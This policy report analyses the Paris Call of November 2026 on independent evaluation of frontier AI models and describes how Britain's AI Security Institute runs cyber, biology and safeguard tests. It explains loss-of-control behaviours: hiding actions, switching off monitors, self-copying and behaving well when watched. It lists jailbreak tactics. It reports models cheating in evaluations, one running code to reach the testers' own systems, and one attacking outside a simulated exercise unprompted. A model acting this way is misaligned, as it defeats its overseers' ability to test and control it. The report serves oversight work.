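# Independent evaluations for misuse and loss of control under the Paris Call of November 2026

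## Model evaluations and the Paris meeting of 9 November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration on how to test frontier models and manage their risks. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Governments, AI companies and civil-society groups signed the declaration on 9 November 2026, and others may still join. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating these models, back independent third-party evaluation, and agree to publish non-sensitive findings.

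The text followed a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired the same day, as the Paris Peace Forum opened. About 50 people took part, according to *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), a notice from the Élysée, the president's office. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the guests, who attended in Paris or by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, and the heads of seven AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI took part, as did Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded the safety organisation LawZero.

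The French government presents the Paris meeting as a follow-up to the G7 summit at Évian, where heads of government met the leaders of AI laboratories on 17 June. SecurityWeek reported that Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but complained of a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

After the November meeting, Macron wrote on X that everyone present had made commitments on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* gives them in English: better independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The documents support a weaker claim. Several governments at the meeting may not have signed anything, and the signatories agreed to publish only part of what evaluators find.

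### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. Testers choose a task and a scoring rule, run the model on the task, usually many times, and count the results. How to interpret the results depends on which of the three things the testers designed the task to measure.

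A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying the work showed the model could exploit security weaknesses. Success at a task proves that a model can do it, but failure is less conclusive, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have given it poor instructions, no tools and too few attempts. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence of safety.

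A tendency evaluation measures what a model does when it has a choice. For example, testers might ask a model to tidy up a company's files and forbid it to open one folder, but set up the task so that opening the folder is the quickest way to finish. They repeat the test and count how often the model breaks the rule and how often it admits it. These tests can miss bad behaviour if it is rare. If a model breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of finding no violations, but a million runs by customers would produce around a hundred.

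The remaining kind of evaluation tests safeguards. A tester poses as someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent. If the model refuses, the tester tries again in another language, as a scene in a novel, or in small pieces that each look harmless. This is a form of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that they find the weaknesses first. The useful result is how much effort it takes to get through, because a safeguard that holds off a specialist team for weeks gives more protection than one an amateur can defeat in ten minutes, even though both eventually fail. These results go out of date quickly, since somebody may find a new trick the day after the test.

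None of these can replace the others. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may contain no information about them, or it may contain a great deal and have good safeguards. Its answers look the same either way, so testers can tell which is true only by using a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Only the developer can supply that version, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

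### Misuse and loss of control

The signatories' common framework centres on two groups of dangers. The first is "dangerous misuse", including in cyberattacks and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) field. The second, which includes loss of control, covers the risks of growing autonomy and of misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help. The danger comes from the user's intentions, and the model may be working exactly as designed. An evaluator therefore acts as a harmful user and tests how much more the model would help than a search engine and a textbook could. This requires a capability evaluation, which measures what help the model could give, and a safeguard evaluation, which measures how much of that help the safeguards let through.

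Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. A model that deletes the wrong files but stops when told to has made a mistake, but its operators are still in control. For loss of control, the model would also need some way to keep going, such as hiding what it did, switching off the software that monitors it or copying itself to another machine. Evaluators therefore need to find out whether the model tends to act against instructions and whether it has the skill to prevent its operators from correcting or stopping it.

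To test for loss of control, the evaluator gives a harmless instruction and watches for anything the model does beyond it. Filters on dangerous requests do not help, because the request is not dangerous. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. This is a more serious problem for these tests than for misuse tests. A model could spoil a misuse test by doing badly on purpose, but it cannot easily fake skill it lacks, so a strong result is still evidence of capability. Good behaviour in a loss-of-control test is harder to interpret, because a badly behaved model with some cunning would also behave well while observed.

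The same capability finding can bear on both misuse and loss of control. A model that can exploit security weaknesses could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and the same skill might let it escape the closed environment in which its developer runs it. Evaluators also need to test the model's safeguards to assess the first risk, and its own tendencies to assess the second.

### What "independent" can mean

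The full text of the Paris Call, as given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), uses the phrase "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" but does not define "independent". The word can refer to at least four things: who owns the evaluator, who pays it, who chooses the tests, and who decides what the public can read.

A developer's own red team fails on all four counts, however good its work. A private firm that the developer hires has separate owners, but it depends on the developer's fees, it may work from the developer's list of questions, and its contract may give the developer a say over publication. A government institute has its own budget and can choose its own tests. But where no law entitles it to see a model before release, it needs the developer's permission, and it may have to agree beforehand on what stays confidential. Governments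 also have their own interests, since they buy AI systems and want their national companies to do well.

A university researcher who tests the public version of a model and posts the results online may be independent in all these respects, but can use only the public product, and only after release. The most independent evaluator may therefore know the least about the model. Greater access can mean a pre-release version, a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning or, at the most, its weights and the company's documents and staff. Evaluators who need any of these have to ask the developer, which can attach terms.

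Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French news article by Philippe Rioux, opens with the practical question of whether an independent expert will be able to examine a model before its maker puts it into service. Rioux found that the Call leaves the terms of access open and sets no timetable or penalties.

### Who signed

Official and press pages from the first two days give different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, lists the heads of six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the smaller or more specialised Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The four civil-society signatories are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute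 of international relations. According to a note under the names, the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

The Dutch government's page, from the morning of 10 November, lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six on the Canadian page. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and lists no civil-society groups. Technomedia, working on 10 November from the list that the Élysée had published, counted twelve states, including Kenya, and reported that Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were missing from the list. That evening, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, by the trade journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), still listed the same six states as the Canadian page.

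| List | Date | States | Companies | Civil-society groups | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada | 9 November | 6 | 10 | 4 | absent |
| Government.nl | 10 November, morning | 9 | 9 | none listed | present |
| Technomedia, from the Élysée's list | 10 November | 12 | 10 | 7 | absent |
| Stanciuc | 10 November, evening | 6 | 10 | no count | absent |

Most of this evidence is consistent. The Canadian list looks like an early version of a list that later grew. Its text also seems slightly older, because its sentence on urgent tasks lacks the word "verification", which appears on the Dutch page and in the official English version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). If the first six states stayed on, the twelve states of 10 November are those six, Kenya and five more, possibly including Sierra Leone. Sakana AI is probably a signatory,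 since Technomedia's count of ten companies matches the ten on the Canadian list.

The Dutch page lists Britain and Japan as signatories, but the French list does not. The nine states on the Dutch page are France and the eight whose leaders attended, according to the French communiqué, so whoever drew up the Dutch list may have taken the states from a list of participants. No official has confirmed this, and it would not explain the companies, because the Dutch page includes Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, which were not among the seven at the meeting. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the prime minister joining the call, thanking Macron and offering the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but does not mention a signature. France gathers the endorsements, so its list should carry more weight than the Dutch one. On that basis, Britain and Japan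 had taken part but had not signed as of 10 November.

The ten companies include Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators; Synthesia, which makes video avatars; and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. A promise to open frontier models to outside evaluators requires little of such companies. It requires far more of OpenAI and Anthropic, and any doubt about what it means also matters far more for them.

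### Who is missing

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China did not sign either, and no Chinese company is among the ten. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also missing. Google's absence stands out because the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, attended the G7 lunch in June with Altman and Amodei, whose companies both signed in November. SecurityWeek described the three men as leading three of the most powerful AI companies.

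Google, Meta and xAI, the three American companies missing from the Paris Call, had made related promises at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Technomedia recalled that companies there accepted outside evaluation in principle. They also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold they had set themselves. Staying out of the Paris Call does not cancel those promises, but it means the three companies have not agreed to the common methods and shared publication that would let outsiders compare their results with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

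OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the American government has not joined it. This affects the companies because signatories commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities, and the three companies' national authority is American.

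## What the Paris Call commits its signatories to on outside evaluation

Four passages of the Paris Call deal with the evaluation of frontier models. In three of them, all the signatories promise a common way of testing, the publication of some results, and third-party evaluation under national authorities. In the other, developers promise to support outside evaluators. This promise is the weakest, although developers are the only signatories who can give evaluators access.

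The versions of the Paris Call published by Government.nl and the Élysée list verification among the areas in which the signatories want "tangible and immediate results", while the version from the Prime Minister of Canada omits it.

Evaluation tests a model, while verification checks whether a company has kept its word. Suppose a company lends a model to a government institute for testing, trains it for three more weeks and then releases it. Even if the institute does excellent work, its findings may describe a model that no customer uses. To detect the change, somebody would have to compare the two versions or see the company's training records. But the word "verification" does not appear in any of the commitments that follow, so the Canadian version makes it an aim but not a duty.

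### A common way of testing

The first commitment is for "policy makers, researchers and developers" to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common standards, tools and methods. The framework is to cover loss of control as well as misuse in "the cyber and CBRN domains", so a company that tested only whether its model helps people make nerve agents would be evaluating only some of these risks.

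Common methods matter because small choices in a test can greatly change the result. Suppose two companies give their models the same set of hacking tasks, and each model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt. One company allows a single attempt per task and reports a success rate of about 20%. The other allows ten attempts, counts a task as solved if any of them works, and reports about 89%. The models are equally capable, but someone reading both reports would think one was far more dangerous. If the companies agreed on attempts, tools and scoring, an authority could compare laboratories and track the risks from one version of a model to the next, which is the benefit Technomedia sees in the plan.

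Under this passage, a company can run the common tests itself, without an outside evaluator. Technomedia interprets the Call as an attempt to make companies' assessments of their own models comparable. Developers will also help write the framework. They know their models best, and tests designed without them might be outdated by the time they are released. But evaluators lose some independence if they must use tests that developers helped choose, and the signatories did not settle who decides when researchers and developers disagree about a test.

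The signatories also did not agree on what level of risk would be too high. Two companies could get the same score on the same test and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking the Call.

### Publishing "non-sensitive" findings

The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also plan a public repository, which "could encompass" test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and results. The promise to publish is firmer than it may look, since the signatories did not qualify it with "where appropriate", but it covers only "non-sensitive" findings from the signatories' own evaluations.

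Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some findings. A report that explains how a model helped a tester get past a difficult step in making a pathogen could help a reader do the same. Publishing a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer has fixed the weakness. But companies also use "sensitive" for trade secrets, and a company could stretch the word to cover results that are only embarrassing. The signatories did not define the term or choose anyone to apply it.

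Leaving it undefined could bias what the public sees, because the findings with the strongest reasons for secrecy are often the ones that show real danger. If evaluators run ten tests for CBRN misuse, and the model gives serious help in two of them, the signatories might publish the eight reassuring results and withhold the other two. Readers of the repository would then see only evidence that the model is safe. The signatories could instead publish the conclusion without the hazardous details, for example that the model exceeded a certain level of danger in two tests. They could also list the withheld findings by subject, but they did not promise to do either.

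The word "our" also leaves a gap. It clearly covers an evaluation that a signatory carries out, but less clearly one that a signatory pays for or one that an outside group performs on a signatory's model. A company could argue that a hired firm's report belongs to the firm, while the firm, which has not signed the Call, could point to a contract that forbids it to publish.

### The collective promise

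The signatories use their strongest language in the second commitment, on responsibility and accountability. They "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised. They want this compliance at every stage of a model's life, under the authorities' supervision and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

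On a generous interpretation, this means outside evaluation of every frontier model from training to retirement. The phrase "across the model lifecycle" supports that view, since the lifecycle begins long before release. But the sentence ties evaluation to compliance with standards, so a narrower interpretation is that outsiders only check whether a company meets the standards that exist. An evaluator with that task would have no mandate to look for dangers those standards don't cover, and would have nothing to check if no authority had set or recognised a standard.

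The value of the promise therefore depends on where a company is based. A government with a strict law can use the Call to remind a company of duties it already has. The home authorities of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are in the United States, which did not sign. The word "recognized" adds some flexibility, because an authority could adopt a standard written by an industry body. That would be quicker than drafting its own but would give companies more influence over the content.

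The signatories also state their purpose, which is to build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". Finding dangers can support adoption, since customers are more likely to buy a product that a competent outsider has examined. The two aims can also conflict, because a search for the worst a model can do may produce a result that delays sales, whereas a certificate that the model met a standard helps them.

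### The developers' own promise

Developers have a separate list of duties, which contains the only sentence on outside evaluation that applies to them alone. They commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators". The sentence qualifies this commitment twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" before it and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" after it.

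| Wording | What a company could decline because of it |
|---|---|
| "where appropriate" | Any evaluation of a model for which it considers outside testing unsuitable |
| "proportionate to the risk" | A long or deep evaluation of a model that it rates as low-risk |
| "support" | Help beyond a minimum, such as staff time or money |
| "qualified" | An evaluator whose skill or security it doubts |
| "as appropriate" | A particular kind of access, such as a version without safeguards |
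| "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Any request that goes further than what it already grants |

Some of these conditions are sensible. An image-generator company such as Black Forest Labs has little reason to pay for a test of whether its models can copy themselves to another machine. A developer has to protect its weights from theft, so it should be able to turn away an evaluator with poor security. Existing arrangements may include agreements with governments that a vaguer international text should not disturb.

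A more basic problem with "proportionate to the risk" is that nobody knows the risk of a new model before testing it. The developer tests first, and under this condition its estimate of the risk determines how much outside testing is reasonable. Outside evaluators are most useful when the developer has underestimated a danger, but in those cases the condition would justify a light evaluation.

The condition about existing practices is the broadest. Under it, a company would keep the promise by doing no more than it did on 8 November, whether it already gives a government institute early access or gives outsiders very little.

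Developers accepted firmer wording elsewhere in the same list. They commit to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" without the qualifier "where appropriate", although they do not specify when or to whom. They also commit to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The drafters therefore knew how to cover the period before release, but they did not include those words in the sentence on outside evaluation.

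The collective promise is therefore hard to reconcile with the developers' promise. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic commit with everyone else to strict compliance and independent evaluation, but as developers they commit to support such evaluation when it is appropriate. A company under pressure would probably argue that the specific promise defines its share of the general one, as lawyers often do with contracts. A government could answer that its standards determine what is appropriate, which is a much stronger argument where those standards are law.

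A hypothetical company finishes training a model in March and lets its own engineers use it from April. In May it gives a consultancy ten days with the finished product, with safeguards switched on, under a contract that keeps the report confidential. It releases the model in June. Unless a national standard required more, the company could say it had kept its promise at every step, because it supported an evaluation by people it considered qualified, in a form it considered appropriate, on its usual terms. A clear breach would take more blatant conduct, such as hiding a known risk or refusing every outside evaluator for a model the company itself rates as dangerous.

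The developers' list also covers models whose weights anyone can download. Developers "acknowledge" the importance of addressing the risk that people will remove such a model's safeguards, and they name abliteration, a technique for editing a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. Testing such a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about the danger after release, so evaluators would need to test what it can do with the safeguards removed. The developers do not commit to that test.

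### What the signatories left open

Technomedia's complaint that the Call has no terms of access, timetable or penalties covers only some of the gaps. A government or company that wanted to carry out the promises would have to settle at least seven matters:

- Who counts as an evaluator. The signatories use the words "credible", "competent", "independent" and "qualified", but they set no criteria and name no body to accredit anyone. A developer can in practice make its own list.
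- When access begins. An evaluator who arrives after release can warn the public, but cannot prevent the first harm. One who arrives a week before release may have time for only a few tests, and engineers inside the company may have been using the model for months.
- Who pays. Testing a frontier model takes specialists and a great deal of computing power. If the developer pays, the evaluator has a customer to please. If nobody does, only governments and rich foundations can take part.
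- Who decides what is sensitive. The choice could fall to the developer, the evaluator, a national authority or a joint panel, and each would probably draw the line in a different place.
- By when. The signatories speak of urgency and "immediate results", but the text contains no dates, and no plan for a further meeting to check on progress.
- What happens to a signatory that breaks its word. The text has no penalties and no procedure for complaints.
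- What happens after a bad result. No developer has to delay a release, fix a weakness or even reply to an evaluator. Technomedia asks who would have the power to make a company postpone a launch if an independent test found a danger.

Liability could provide indirect answers to the last two questions. Policy makers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage. If courts could hold a company responsible for harm that an evaluator had warned about, the company would have a strong reason to act on the warning. But recognising a need does not commit any government to pass a law, and the signatories list legal certainty for AI companies as one of the aims.

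Another promise might help evaluators whose contracts stop them from speaking publicly. Policy makers commit to offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. The channels are to be open to "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which could include the staff of an outside testing firm. An evaluator who found a serious danger that the developer then ignored could alert an authority without publishing anything. The promise binds only governments that signed, so evaluators who work in California gain no new protection from the American government.

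### Earlier promises in Seoul and New York

The signatories name several earlier texts as groundwork for the Paris Call. Two of them directly concern outside evaluation, and each goes further than the Call on at least one point.

At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They accepted outside evaluation in principle, but committed only to consider outside evaluators' results as appropriate and to explain how, if at all, they involved outsiders. The commitments were stronger on what companies were to do after a bad result. Each company was to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, check whether its models were approaching them, and reduce the risk if they were. If it could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies were also to publish their safety frameworks before the next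 summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Seoul commitments have a weakness, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, but a company that crossed its threshold would have to stop. In the Paris Call, developers promise to build the means to shut a model down, but they do not name an evaluation result that would require them to use it.

Finland and Norway launched the September text, a joint statement from governments alone, on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

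These leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". Both phrases are useful to evaluators, because the first puts testing before release and the second ties access to what they need to assess risks. If they cannot assess a danger without a version of the model that lacks safeguards, a company that refuses them that version has not given them sufficient access.

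The leaders asked companies to write the "mandatory" testing into their own protocols, which the companies can change. Only a law would make the testing mandatory in the usual sense, and the leaders did not commit to passing one. They did ask governments to coordinate common standards and to give countries in all regions access to "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

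France did not sign the September call at its launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that France had still not signed, nor had Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States or China. The article warned against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle, and noted that the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. The call stayed open to other leaders. Seven weeks later, France and its co-signatories credited the September call as part of the groundwork for the Paris Call.

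| | Seoul, 2024 | September call, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Companies | Governments and the European Commission | Governments, companies and civil-society groups |
| Outside evaluation | Accepted in principle | Requested from companies | Promised collectively; developers support it "where appropriate" |
| Access for evaluators | No level set | "Sufficient" to assess risks | No level set |
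| Testing before release | Companies assess risks before deployment | Requested as "mandatory" | Covered only by "across the model lifecycle" |
| After a bad result | No development or deployment above the company's own threshold | States might meet when models reach certain capabilities | No duty to act |

Five of the six states on the first Paris list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the September call, which asked for sufficient access. France had not. In the November text, developers instead offer support "as appropriate", but the five states gained the developers' signatures, as no company had accepted the September requests.

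### Whether the Call lacks teeth

Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting that the companies had promised shutdown switches and outside testing but agreed on no shared risk limits. She also reported that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call was too weak.

The lack of penalties and the lack of limits are separate weaknesses. If the Call set penalties but no limits, a company could be punished for refusing an evaluator, but it could also admit one, read an alarming report and release the model anyway. Limits would at least make a breach visible, even without penalties. If signatories had agreed, for example, that no company should release a model that lets a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, an outside evaluator could report that a model had crossed that line, and customers, journalists and legislators would know what that meant. Without a common limit, people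 can dispute how serious each alarming result is.

One argument for a flexible text is that it could attract a varied group of signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI compete for the same customers, and the states involved have different laws and industries. Requiring access to weights, or a fixed number of weeks of testing before release, might have driven some of them away. A text that prescribed tests in detail would also soon need replacing, because tests go out of date as models improve. And companies need common methods of measurement before they can share a limit. If the same model could score 20% under one company's method and 89% under another's, a rule that no model may score above 50% would be unfair and easy to evade.

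That argument is persuasive for the framework but much less so for the other gaps. Signatories could have set a date for the first common tests without knowing what the tests would contain. They could have chosen someone to decide which findings are sensitive. They could also have required developers to answer evaluators' reports in writing, which would take little effort and reveal no secrets. In Seoul, competing companies had accepted a deadline and promised to stop in extreme cases, so such terms do not always drive companies away. The loose wording also did not bring in Google, Meta or the American government.

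The Call is therefore best read as an agreement to work out common tests, with a weak promise of access. CeSIA's criticism of the current text is right. How useful the text becomes depends on governments, because the developers' qualifiers matter less wherever an authority sets its own standard.

### Britain's plan for the G20

The most visible follow-up has come from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In September, before the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common global principles and standards that secure the necessary transparency and access. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters and AFP, quotes the speech. On the evening of the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité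 internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that London wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

Three days later Britain and Norway agreed on a smaller step. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans for Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share good practice on security, testing and evaluation, and to exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The Paris Call recommends this sort of technical cooperation, although the statement does not mention the Call. The plans depend on available resources and create no legal obligations, and they give neither institute any new right to examine a company's model.

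Burnham gave the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, more detail of his plan on 30 November. He said nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) refers to the proposed agreement as the Manchester Compact and reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

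"Independent safety checks" could mean anything from testing by a government institute with early access to testing by a consultant with the public product, so the compact would face the same questions of definition as the Paris Call. Those questions may take a while to settle. In a written answer of 27 November (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Chris Elmore, replying for the Foreign Office, promised full details of Britain's G20 priorities only after the group's summit in Miami.

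A G20 agreement could reach further than the Paris Call because the United States and China are both members, but that would also make it harder to get. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a plan with four principles of oversight that has to accommodate American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. Disagreements and a tight schedule add to the difficulty. A text acceptable to all these parties might well contain more qualifiers like "where appropriate".

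Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces a dedicated AI law, while Parliament presses for stronger domestic oversight. The Paris Call's collective promise relies on standards from national authorities. If those authorities wait for an international agreement, and that agreement refers back to national standards, companies can continue on their present terms in the meantime.

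Those terms come from arrangements that predate the Call, and they vary between countries and companies. Three questions apply to each arrangement: who evaluates the model, what access the evaluators get and how early, and how much of their findings the public can read.

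## How Britain's AI Security Institute tests for misuse and loss of control

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release and publishes much of its method. It began work in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Two results from autumn 2026 illustrate these tests. In a misuse test, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. In a loss-of-control test, one of those models attacked people outside a simulated exercise, although nobody had told it to.

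### How a cyber test works

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag task. The evaluators build a small computer system with a weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, that the model can reach by exploiting the weakness. They give the model a command line and ordinary security tools, and tell it which machines it may attack. If the model submits the right string, a program marks the task as solved, so nobody has to judge the attack. The evaluators repeat the task and report the share of attempts that succeeded.

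The Decoder reports that the institute has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced ones. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 99% on the practitioner tasks and 71.4% on the expert ones. Once a model passes nearly every task at a level, evaluators need harder tasks to measure further improvement.

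The AI Security Institute's harder test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps. In May 2026 the institute described its ranges as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has a foothold. A late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one of them, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 solved it in three of ten. With so few attempts, that gap could easily be due to chance. The institute concluded that testing a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what the best models can do.

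The evaluators also have to decide how much computing power a model may use in attempting a task. Raising the limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving, according to an entry in the AI Security Institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*. A low limit saves money, but a criminal with a larger budget could get more out of the model than the test measured.

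### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The institute built its newer ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route in, so a model has to find a weakness they did not intend (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The simulated network also went through a security review and threat modelling, in which designers work out likely attacks in advance, according to the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

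The institute ran three OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher.

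| Range | Network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
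| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Some of the test's limits are serious. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a real one might notice the intruder within five hours and shut it out. Thesis9 also reports that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, so the result overstates how much of the route it had to find. The safeguards were off, so the runs show what a criminal could do after getting past them or stealing the model, but little about what an ordinary customer could do.

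Even so, two models got in every time and another never did, a difference far too large to be chance. The government's National Cyber Security Centre took the result seriously. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

Cheating is another reason to read cyber scores with care. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag by a shortcut scores the same as one that broke in as intended, unless somebody reads the record of the run. The staff also learned something about one model's tendencies from a test of hacking skill. They had set up the task wrongly, so it couldn't be solved. The institute reported that the model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside internet service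 in an attempt to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Measuring help with dangerous science

A cyber test can let the model do the whole job. For biological or chemical weapons, a person would still have to do the laboratory work, so evaluators need to know how much a model adds to what that person could manage anyway. The usual method resembles a drug trial:

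1. Recruit people with similar training, such as science students with no experience of the task.
2. Divide them at random into two groups. Both may use the internet and textbooks, but only one may use the model.
3. Give everyone the same harmless task, which needs skills similar to those that a dangerous one would need, and the same amount of time.
4. Have experts mark the work without knowing which group each person was in.
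5. Compare the two success rates.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or more determined. The comparison group matters too, because a 40% success rate among people with the model would be alarming if 5% succeeded without it, but much less so if 38% did.

Recruiting enough people is difficult. Suppose 16 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it. The success rates are 40% and 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 40 percentage points, so the model could be helping novices hardly at all or a great deal. A larger trial would narrow the range, but recruiting and training several hundred people takes months, and by then the developer may have released a better model.

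The choice of model version and participants can also distort the result. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to help, and the trial would then measure the refusals. Participants who have never used such a system may ask poor questions, which makes the advantage look smaller than it would be for an experienced user.

Evaluators therefore need quicker tests alongside these trials. One is to put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically, although a correct answer does not show that a novice could act on it. In October 2026 the institute published another kind of test, a check of whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools gives less protection. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its first public analysis of two years of test results,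 covers biology and chemistry as well as cyber security, autonomous behaviour and safeguards.

### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test begins with a list of requests that a model should refuse. The red team makes these requests directly before it tries to get around the safeguards. The most valuable finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for many different requests, because thousands of people can copy it once one person has discovered it. The testers record how much effort the method took and how many of the requests it worked on.

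Testers also have to check the quality of the answers. Some tricks get a model to answer but make the answer vague or wrong, and so of little use to an attacker. Testers can compare it with the answer from a version of the model without safeguards to see how much of the dangerous capability the trick makes available.

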